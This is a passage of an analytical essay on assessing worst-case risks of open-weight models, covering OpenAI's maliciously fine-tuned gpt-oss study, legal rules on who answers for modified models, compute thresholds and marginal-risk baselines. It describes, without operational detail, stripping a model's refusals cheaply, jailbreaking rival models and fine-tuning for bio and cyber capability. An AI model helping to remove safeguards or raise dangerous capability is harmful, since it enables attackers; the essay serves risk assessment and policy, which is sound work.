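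METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High", such as which expert baselines a model has to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

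The verdict in biology depends on which baseline and which test count. On Tacit Knowledge, every model, including the altered gpt-oss, beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. METR counted o3 as above the experts on all but one of the four biology tests OpenAI used at first. The exception was ProtocolQA, so that test may have strongly influenced how both models were classified. OpenAI turned down a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA because it measured something the other tests did not, which is a sensible reason to keep it. But without the thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell how close gpt-oss came to High, or whether OpenAI held it to the same standard as o3.

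### What OpenAI did not try

The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model. Their datasets were small and uneven. The cyber set covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, giving the model little more than a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have had better results with systems that divide an attack among several agents, and an attacker could add specialised security software or combine gpt-oss with other models.

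OpenAI also did not restore the biological and chemical documents it had filtered out before training, or give the model further general training before reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Of the omissions OpenAI lists, this is probably the most important for biology, while the simple scaffolds may matter more for cybersecurity.

All of these methods were open to the attacker that OpenAI described. The study can therefore show what one serious attempt achieved, but not the most that such an attacker could achieve. OpenAI says something similar in the model card, where it calls its results on the security challenges likely "lower bounds". In the notation used for reachable capability,

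$$S_{\text{released}} \le S_{\text{altered}} \le R(w)$$

where the two $S$ terms are the best scores OpenAI obtained before and after retraining. The study moved the estimate from the first term to the second. Nobody knows how far the second is from $R(w)$. The second inequality also holds only if some downloader in the class can train a model as well as OpenAI can, which was doubtful in 2025 and becomes more plausible as public training tools improve.

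A lower bound can be enough to show that a model is above a threshold, but to show that a model is below one, the result has to be low enough to allow for capabilities the testers missed. The cyber result meets that standard fairly well for August 2025, because a model that can't complete an easy simulated attack is far below the threshold. OpenAI may well have been right that gpt-oss was also below High in biology, but the margin there was much smaller. The altered model was about level with o3 on several tests, o3 was close to the threshold, and the strongest evidence that gpt-oss fell short came from two tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

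The study also shows only what OpenAI could do with mid-2025 methods. Because OpenAI published scores from before and after it altered the model, gpt-oss would be a good candidate for retesting with newer methods. But testers would have to rebuild most of the experiment, because OpenAI withheld the altered weights and described the training only in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

### Later releases

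The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that comparable tests have been rare since then. When OpenAI presented *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the paper was still about gpt-oss rather than a newer model.

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter model to imitate its larger Muse Spark, a process called distillation. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, reports no test of a version that Meta had fine-tuned to be dangerous. Meta reasoned that Glimmer fell outside its framework for frontier models because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but still assessed the risks as a precaution.

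Meta tested Glimmer directly in chemistry and biology. It scored below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, on all six published benchmarks. On virology troubleshooting, for example, Glimmer scored 37.0% and Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. The gap was under two points on ProtocolQA, where Glimmer scored 80.2% and Kimi K3 scored 81.9%. These scores can't be compared with OpenAI's expert baseline of 54%, because OpenAI made the test harder by rewriting the multiple-choice questions to require written answers.

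Meta did not report separate tests of Glimmer for cybersecurity and loss of control. It inferred a risk of "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark 1.0, which is broadly stronger, had received that rating. The inference is reasonable for Glimmer as released but less secure for an altered copy, since further development can let a weaker model overtake a stronger one. GPT-3.5 with a scaffold, for example, outperformed GPT-4 with plain prompting. Meta published the full-precision weights specifically for fine-tuning and research, so it expected people to develop the model further. A seven-figure test would probably be excessive for a model of this size, but removing Glimmer's refusals and briefly fine-tuning it on security tasks would cost little and test the inference directly.

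Two months later, Meta published a far more capable model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the 816-billion-parameter model met the release thresholds in the company's framework. Because the weights would be public, Meta gave the model additional safety training, and it reports strong safeguards across the risks it measured. The announcement does not mention testing a maliciously fine-tuned version. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will follow soon.

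The ease of removing gpt-oss's refusals showed that the extra safety training is not a substitute for such a test. Muse Spark Open was released with software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Downloaders therefore had public tools for the main kind of training that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, though they would still need the data and the computing power.

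## When a modified model counts against the original developer

Suppose a biology company downloads Muse Spark Open, trains it on private laboratory records and publishes a version that crosses a danger threshold. Meta could object that it never gave the model that ability. A standard based on reachable capability would still count the company's work against Meta's release, so the standard has to specify which changes count against the original developer.

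### The objection and the reply

The objection is that people should answer for what they add. The modifier chooses the data, pays for the computing power and is the first person able to test the result, while the original developer may never learn that the modified version exists. If developers were responsible for everything strangers add, their legal position would depend on the strangers' skill and money. EU product rules partly reflect this idea by allowing a product to count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

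The usual argument for counting a modified model against its original developer is that a release includes the modifications the developer could foresee. People download weights to modify them, and the training the developer paid for is usually the most expensive part of the modified version. The developer doesn't need to know who will modify the model or with what data, just as a ladder maker can expect overloading and test for it without knowing which customer will do it.

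The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is which modifications to count before release, when deciding whether a model crosses a capability threshold. The other is who must test a modified model and answer for any harm it causes. The objection to counting modifications against the original developer is strong on the question of responsibility but weaker on measurement, because the harm is the same regardless of who made the final improvement in capability. A regulator could count a modification when judging the original release and still hold the modifier responsible for publishing the modified model.

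### Three cases

The original developer can't object that somebody else supplied a modified model's ability if the downloader only removed its refusals. The ability came from the original training, and exposing it can cost less than $200. The person who removed the refusals may still be to blame for what follows.

It is less clear whether light specialisation should count against the original developer. A security firm might spend $50,000 fine-tuning a model on its own reports of past break-ins. Some of the improvement would come from the reports and some from knowledge the model already had, and nobody could easily separate the two. But the developer could run a similar experiment before release for a similar sum, as OpenAI did with its security puzzles, so it can't fairly call the result unforeseeable. It has a better case if the firm's data are unusual, because it can test only with a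 substitute.

The objection is strongest for heavy retraining with new data. In the earlier hypothetical example, the biology start-up raises the published model's score from 45 to 64 but could reach only 15 on its own. The score passes the threshold of 60 only with both the weights and the start-up's work, so there is no correct way to say whose ability it is. The start-up knows what is in its data, has the money to test its version and decides whether to publish it, so it should have the main responsibility for that version. The original developer should still count such work in its own assessment if the start-up's budget is no larger than the one the standard assumes.

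### A line drawn with one adverb

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to dual-use foundation models. Its definition (Federal Register, 2023) covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed dangerous tasks well or "could be easily modified" to do so. A model could meet the definition even if it had technical safeguards.

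The order therefore counted easy changes against the original developer. Removing refusals is surely easy, and the $50,000 fine-tune probably is too. A multimillion-dollar retraining on private data probably isn't, but the order's list of definitions doesn't include "easily", and the order doesn't specify who is responsible for harder changes.

The clause had little chance to affect which models were reported. Companies had to report their training plans, protection of the weights and test results to the government, but until the Department of Commerce set detailed conditions, this duty applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A smaller model that someone could easily make dangerous met the definition but did not have to be reported.

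President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 order instead expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 went further in holding the original developer responsible for other people's changes. An early draft counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later version, as analysed by the California State Assembly, set a threshold: fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations created a new covered model.

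Both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in late August 2024, and the governor vetoed it. The final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also introduced "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software and copies fine-tuned with up to 3×10²⁵ operations.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivatives caused or materially enabled mass casualties or similarly grave harm. It would also have forbidden release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. But developers would have needed the ability to shut down only the copies they controlled. The bill therefore partly accommodated the objection, since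 developers would have had to anticipate other people's changes but not control or guarantee what those people did.

The final version seems to contain a drafting mistake. The legislature added a $10 million cost condition to the rule for new covered models, presumably to protect small companies, but the condition also appears in the definition of a derivative. Read literally, that definition covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the copy whose refusals were removed for $200.

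The mistake would probably have weakened the bill less than a literal reading implies. A court might have read the bill more sensibly, and the developer's tests still had to assess "post-training modifications", a term that covered fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. If a cheaply altered copy caused a disaster, the harm could also count as "materially enabled" by the original model.

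### The European one-third line

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The provider is the party with legal duties under the AI Act. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

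If the original model is classed as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so is the modified model. The modifier must then notify the Commission, but has to document only the modification.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning does not qualify. A provider's continuous duty to assess risk covers changes it makes or commissions, while the guidelines treat changes by others separately. Changes by others that are too small to make them providers therefore count against the original developer only to the extent that it must anticipate them before release. After release, nobody has to assess the altered version as its provider.

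The Commission's reason for the one-third compute threshold is close to the reply about foreseeable alteration. It considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a change above that threshold would affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can often foresee the effects of smaller changes, which fits the Code of Practice's requirement that developers test what misuse actors could do. But computing power is a poor measure of foreseeability, because the effects of a huge training run on ordinary code may be easier to predict than those of a small one on secret laboratory records.

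### California and New York now

California enacted a different law, SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

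SB 53 covers the versions a developer deploys itself but has no category for derivatives made by others. An altered copy of a frontier model would presumably still be a frontier model, since the original training counts towards the total computing power. But the person who altered it becomes a frontier developer only if they use, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the definition. On the most natural reading, somebody else's training run doesn't count towards that amount, so most people who download a model have no duties under the law.

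The original developer may still have to consider the risks from its model after others modify it. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for modification, and it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk to which development or deployment materially contributes. A large developer that publishes weights could hardly call fine-tuning unforeseeable. But the law lets each company write its own framework for assessing risk, so the law doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a company should assume.

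The amendment to New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same wording (New York State Assembly, 2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original RAISE Act also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer derived it from one by knowledge distillation, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Meta used this method to make Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. The amendment removed the distillation provision, so a distilled model that takes less than 10²⁶ operations to train now falls outside the definition, even if it retains much of the larger model's ability.

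| Rule | When a modifier takes on the duties | Who answers for smaller changes by others |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not specified | The original developer, if the change is easy |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million | The original developer, with a possible gap for cheap fine-tuning |
| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original training compute, as an indicative test | The original developer, if it had to anticipate them; otherwise nobody |
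| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations of the modifier's own, on the most natural reading | Nobody expressly; the original developer may have to consider foreseeable ones |

### What one third costs

The European threshold is one third of the computing used to train the original model, so it allows much more modification of some models than of others. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the 120-billion-parameter version took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train. One third of that is 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

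Now take a model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, and assume that each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The cost of one third is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \times 2 \approx 139 \text{ million dollars}$$

where 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Model trained with 3×10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, in chip-hours | 2.1 million | 208 million |
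| One third, in chip-hours | 0.7 million | 69 million |
| Cost of one third | $1.4 million | $139 million |
| Chip time that $10 million buys, compared with the original training | 238% | 2.4% |

A proportional threshold therefore lets a modifier spend about a hundred times as much on the larger model before crossing it. At $4 an hour, both costs would double but the ratio would stay the same. A modifier of the larger model could use 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, without crossing the European threshold. Reaching SB 1047's limit of 3×10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour, whatever the size of the original model.

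The Commission has a reasonable argument for a proportional rule. Training a larger model on the same text takes more computing power, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. But a third of the original computing power is a high threshold. In ordinary training, it corresponds to roughly a third of the text, or 5 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion, while O'Brien and colleagues used only 300 million to attack their filtered models. Danger also depends on the ability a model reaches, which may take only a small share of the original training.

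The line also rises as training gets more expensive. The NTIA cites an estimate that the training costs of leading models double about every ten months. If that continued, a line at $139 million for one generation of models would be at $278 million ten months later, although the cost of making a model dangerous might not have risen.

A modifier's duties could begin much earlier if the original developer keeps its training compute private. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that if the modifier of a model with systemic risk doesn't know this figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. At the prices used here, that much compute costs about $4.6 million, a thirtieth of the limit that would apply to the larger model if its developer had published the figure.

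### Using a line to limit the standard

A line of this kind could make the "any downloader" standard easier to apply. Let $L$ be the largest modification that the rule counts against the original developer, and let $C_L(w,a)$ be the best that downloader $a$ can get from the weights without exceeding it. The developer then has to estimate

$$R_L(w) = \max_{a \in D} C_L(w,a)$$

and does not have to consider larger modifications. Whoever makes one must assess the result.

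Setting $L$ at one third gives odd results for both models in the example, where the reference downloader can spend up to $10 million. For gpt-oss, the original developer's assessment would stop at changes costing $1.4 million, even though the downloader could spend more. For the larger model, the line would be $139 million, far above the downloader's budget, so it would not limit the assessment at all. A $50 million change to that model would be too expensive for the original developer to have to consider and too small to make the modifier a provider.

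The cut-off for gpt-oss would be safe only if everyone who exceeded it complied with the law. A criminal group that spent $5 million on retraining the model would count as the provider of a new one, but it would be very unlikely to notify the Commission. The original developer should therefore still count what such a group could do with the model.

A better rule would start the modifier's duties where the original developer's assessment stops. If the developer has to consider modifications costing up to $10 million, a company that spends more should assess its own version before publishing it. A fixed sum needs updating as prices change, and companies could argue about what to include in the cost. But the rule would close the gap between $10 million and $139 million, and the modifier would not need to know how much computing power the original took.

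### Many small changes

Several teams can together exceed any of these thresholds even if no single team does. Suppose four teams modify a model one after another, each publishing its version for the next. If each uses 10% of the original training compute, together they have used 40%, but no team has exceeded one third.

The problem gets worse if each modifier compares its work with the latest version instead of the first one. Three teams could then each add just under a third of the running total, and the final model would have used almost $(4/3)^3$, or 2.37, times the original computing power. The modifications together would have taken more computing power than the original training, but none of the three teams would have become a provider.

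SB 1047 might have had a similar gap. If two unrelated companies had each fine-tuned the same copy of a model with 2×10²⁵ operations, neither would have used enough to count as a developer. But their combined 4×10²⁵ operations would have exceeded the limit for a derivative, so on one reading the original developer would no longer have been responsible for the copy either.

Rules can more easily cover developers who deliberately split work among themselves. SB 1047 defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and New York's amendment does the same. The European guidelines count work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. But these provisions don't cover strangers who build on one another's published work without coordinating, as often happens in open-weight development.

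Merging two fine-tuned versions of a model adds little to the count of training compute, and a scaffold adds nothing. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed cost less than 1% of the original training to add. For the larger model, 1% is about $4.2 million, so 33 such changes would stay below the threshold, and one or two might be enough.

A regulator could add up all the modifications in a version's history and give the duty to whoever takes the total over the threshold. That would require reliable records of who changed what, which a malicious modifier would not keep. It could also give the duty to a student who made only the last 1% of the modifications, after large companies had made the rest.

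A duty triggered by capability would avoid some of these problems. Anyone who publishes an altered version that could plausibly cross a danger threshold would have to test it first, however little computing they used. This duty would be harder to apply than a compute line, because modifiers would have to judge whether their own version was dangerous enough to need a test. SB 53 calls for the officials who review its definitions each year to favour ones that people can apply before training begins and that outsiders can check. A regulator could keep a compute line for certainty and add the capability trigger for a few fields, such as virology and offensive hacking, where a small change could matter most. The original developer's assessment would still have to include plausible combinations of public modifications, since some modifiers will ignore both rules.

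## Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

A developer whose model becomes dangerous after other people modify it can also argue that those people could have done the same with something they already had. This defence rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

### The idea and its six steps

Other industries use the idea too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In the debate about open weights, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* invited people to judge open models relative to closed ones or to older technology.

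Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a method. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
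5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers tried the method on two cases. The first was the use of open models to find software flaws to attack. Attackers had automated tools for this long before language models, and defenders can use the same tools. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had automated this work with open models, so they rated the marginal risk as low. They reached the opposite result for the second case, sexualised images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill produce them, and there were already victims.

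The second case shows that the method can count against open models. The case also supports testing altered versions, because much of the added harm came from models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. An analyst who looked only at the original releases would have missed that harm.

### Why defenders of open release favour it

Under a marginal risk standard, critics must show that an open model adds to the risk that already exists without it. Showing that the model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens is not enough, because the same information may be on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They say these studies are insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk, but stress that this does not make them wrong.

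Critics who use the concept also can't assume that closed models are safe, because a comparison with a hosted service has to include how well its safeguards work. And if an equally capable model is already public, blocking a new one deprives users of its benefits and protects hardly anyone. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but closed developers like the concept too. By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and at least four more of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

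The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the concept of marginal risk in a July 2024 report. Its chapter *Public Safety* considers whether open weights would help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or help attackers break into computer systems. The agency found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than public sources on the internet. It called the marginal risk unclear in both areas and asked for research comparing jailbreaking future closed models with altering open ones as ways to get dangerous help.

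"Unclear" is a weaker conclusion than "low", and the finding about weapons is now dated, since a year later OpenAI was treating one of its closed models as High in biology. The chapter also contains a warning about judging models only in the form in which they are released. In a comment to the agency, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed to Evo, a model trained on DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans.

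### Two questions

A small marginal risk means that publishing a model adds little to the harm people could already do with other tools. It does not show that the model is below a capability threshold, because whether it has crossed one depends on what people can do with the model, regardless of what else they could use.

The hypothetical new model scores 45 as released and 64 after a well-funded team has worked on it. Suppose an existing open model scores 48 as released and 62 after the same work. The new model then raises what the team can do by only two points, but both models are above the threshold of 60. The small difference doesn't show that the new model is safe, because the existing model is dangerous too.

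A reply in a LessWrong discussion, *marginal risk is bs*, suggests an example with larger stakes, in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 96%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk, although its own work is extremely dangerous.

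The two questions are harder to separate when a threshold itself contains a comparison. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for instance, only if it gives novices more help than they could get elsewhere. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends thresholds of this kind for harms that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that they state the increase in risk in absolute terms. A percentage alone can mislead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The paper does not settle whether the baseline for measuring the increase should include current AI systems.

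The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes a marginal risk assessment. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and notes that developers often don't make clear which they mean. A model gets the same verdict against the 2023 baseline whenever it comes out, but against the other baseline it might pass merely because a rival released an equally dangerous model the week before.

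Meta's framework of February 2025 is an extreme example of judging a model by its marginal risk. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached Meta's critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If that definition were applied literally, two equally dangerous models published on the same day would both fall below the critical level, because neither would be necessary for the scenario. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. A regulator can avoid the problem by writing a fixed baseline date into the threshold. One option Williams and colleagues mention, citing Chen and Alaga's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), is to compare new models with those available in 2023. The models currently on the market would then matter only for judging a new model's risk relative to theirs.

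### What a small difference can excuse

A small marginal risk is a good reason to relax some precautions. If equally capable weights are already public, a thief gains little by stealing a developer's unpublished ones, so the developer can reasonably spend less on guarding them. Williams and colleagues read the European Code of Practice as allowing this comparison with open models for security measures, but they find it less clear whether the Code allows a similar one for safety measures.

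A small marginal risk may also be a reason to permit a release. When a model that scores 62 is already on thousands of hard drives, blocking one that scores 64 prevents little harm, and the new model may be very useful to people who would not misuse it. But Kapoor and colleagues say that the marginal-risk framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it covers only kinds of harm that people already know about.

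The developer should still have to test the model, report that it crosses the threshold and explain why it wants to publish anyway. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies in 2025 set similar conditions for lowering safeguards after a competitor released a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to acknowledge the change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to reduce it. A developer of open weights could not keep its safeguards stronger through better refusal training, because downloaders can remove the refusals from both models, but thorough filtering of the training data might work.

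A small difference is also a poor defence against liability. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to the owners of five asbestos mines, where working at any two is enough to make a miner ill. Each owner could say the miner would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Small differences can also add up over many releases.

### Comparing like with like

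The difference between the new model and the existing one depends heavily on which versions an assessor compares.

| | Existing model as released (48) | Existing model after well-funded work (62) |
|---|---|---|
| New model as released (45) | −3 | −17 |
| New model after well-funded work (64) | +16 | +2 |

A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could report −3, which compares the two products fairly but ignores how people will alter them. A critic could report +16 by altering only the new model. That credits the new release with the gain from the team's work, although the team could have reached 62 by spending the same money on the existing model. The −17 figure makes the same mistake in the developer's favour, by altering only the existing model. Only +2 measures what the release adds for that team.

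The capability standard therefore has to be the same on both sides. If a rule judges the new model by reachable capability, it should judge the existing one that way too, with the same downloader, budget, time and methods. Let $V$ be everything that downloader $a$ could already use, and let $C(v, a)$ be the most that $a$ could get from item $v$ in that set. The capability that the release adds for this downloader is

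$$\Delta(a) = \max\left(0,\; C(w,a) - \max_{v \in V} C(v,a)\right)$$

The zero is there because people can keep using the old model after a developer publishes a weaker one. The −3 would not mean that the release had made anyone safer.

The formula also shows why an assessor should not simply subtract one model's highest score from the other's. That difference covers only the best-funded team, which goes from 62 to 64 and was already past the threshold. Suppose a medium-sized team could get 57 from the existing model and 61 from the new one, perhaps because the new one is easier to retrain. That team would cross the threshold for the first time, which probably matters more than the best-funded team's gain.

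Even if the figure of +2 is correct, it may still understate the added risk. Williams and colleagues say a second dangerous model would add nothing to the risk of misuse if bad actors know about the first one, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt all three conditions. A famous new release may reach people who had never heard of the existing model, and two models with different strengths may be more useful to an attacker than either alone.

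### The comparison in the gpt-oss study

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assessed an altered version of gpt-oss both in absolute terms and relative to other open models. In biology, it was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in published procedures. On long written answers, it was within the margin of error of both those models and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added minimal risk beyond that of existing open models.

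The researchers had not fine-tuned the three rival models for harm or given them the same tools, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. This comparison gives the +16 in the invented example. It probably overstates what gpt-oss added, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. The size of the overstatement is unknown because nobody measured what the same training would have done for the rivals.

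OpenAI partly corrected for the difference in tools. In the four tests it ran with SecureBio, it gave DeepSeek R1-0528 a web browser, and the altered gpt-oss still led by about 3 to 5 points. SecureBio's tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because both came out after the analysis was finished, which shows that a baseline can go out of date between the test and the release.

OpenAI also compared the released version of gpt-oss, unaltered, with other open models. When gpt-oss had no browser, some other open model scored about as well or better on most of the biology tests. On the test with long written answers, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the researchers had used jailbreaks to get answers from the other models. That test therefore understates gpt-oss's ability relative to the others.

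The comparison with o3, OpenAI's closed model, has a different bias: it understates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most help an attacker could get by jailbreaking the hosted model or splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. This suited the question about the threshold, but few attackers would get that much help from a model whose provider could watch and ban them. For most of them, gpt-oss may have added more than the comparison suggests.

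### Four baselines

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers disagree on what to compare a model with, and that some use human performance as a baseline. Four baselines are most relevant to open weights.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and older tools | What AI adds in total | Leaves out models that people already have |
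| Closed models | Whether the release is ahead of the overall frontier | Includes abilities that some people can't get from a hosted service |
| Best existing open model | What the release adds for people who can download models | Requires a second round of retraining |
| The world without this release | What the decision to publish changes | May require a forecast of what others will publish |

Web search is the usual baseline in studies that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This baseline suits a threshold with a fixed date, but it exaggerates the risk added by one more release when good models are already public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests measuring that added risk by comparing a new model with other available models. It also warns developers of open models not to make a release depend on how the new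 model compares with their own previous one.

The best existing open model is usually the most informative baseline, because it is what a downloader would otherwise use. It is also easier to assess than a competitor's closed model. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess a competitor's model because they lack information about it. This is much less of a problem when the weights are public, since the developer can download them and repeat its own fine-tuning. OpenAI could have done this with DeepSeek R1-0528, though it would have needed more computing power and staff time.

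The world without the release is the right baseline in principle, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical alternatives, such as offering the same model only through a hosted service. But an assessor can easily pick an alternative that leaves out something important. Suppose an attacker could score 50 using the new model through a hosted service and 64 using its weights. Publishing the weights then seems to add 14 points, but if the attacker could already reach 62 with an existing open model, it adds two.

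Forecasts make this baseline easy to abuse. If another company is due to publish an equally capable model in three months, a release today brings the danger forward by three months, which is less bad than creating a danger that would otherwise never have existed. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning could lead all companies to behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. A regulator would do better to count only what is already available when the developer applies to publish.

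### Closed models and the people they turn away

A closed model is a weak baseline for anyone its provider would refuse or ban. For example, a closed model might score 66 in its developer's tests, but an attacker who has to disguise his requests, and who loses his account when the provider notices, might get only 50 from it. Compared with the test score, the new open model at 64 looks two points worse. But if the closed model were the attacker's only other option, the open model would take him from 50 to 64, which is over the threshold.

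The baseline is weaker for some tasks than for others. Looking for flaws in software is often legitimate work, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed provider may be unable to tell a criminal from a security researcher. For such tasks, an attacker might get almost the full 66. A request for help growing a dangerous virus is probably easier to recognise, so the closed baseline is less realistic in biology.

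In cybersecurity, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Measured against closed models, neither release advanced the frontier, since closed models had had the same abilities for months. But attackers whom closed providers had successfully kept out gained these abilities only when the open models were released. For them, the lag between closed and open models is roughly how long access controls delay a dangerous ability. The lag also gives defenders with access to closed models a head start, and The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports a warning from AISI that defenders now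 have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. The open models are also much cheaper to run, so an attacker can afford more attempts.

This weakens the case for the low risk rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 to automated searches for software flaws. They based the rating on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. According to AISI's figures, defenders still have a lead, but it is shorter than a year earlier, and it helps only those who find and repair their flaws before the open models catch up.

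### Matching the tests to the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues use closed models as the reference for deciding how thoroughly to test an open one.

| Capability of the open release | What Tse and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with it | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
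| Well below it | Simplified tests, with the community and industry governing themselves |

The scheme saves small developers from paying for tests that a weak model doesn't need. It works well when frontier closed models are below the danger threshold and somebody has tested them properly. OpenAI's comparison of the altered gpt-oss with o3 relied on the same reasoning.

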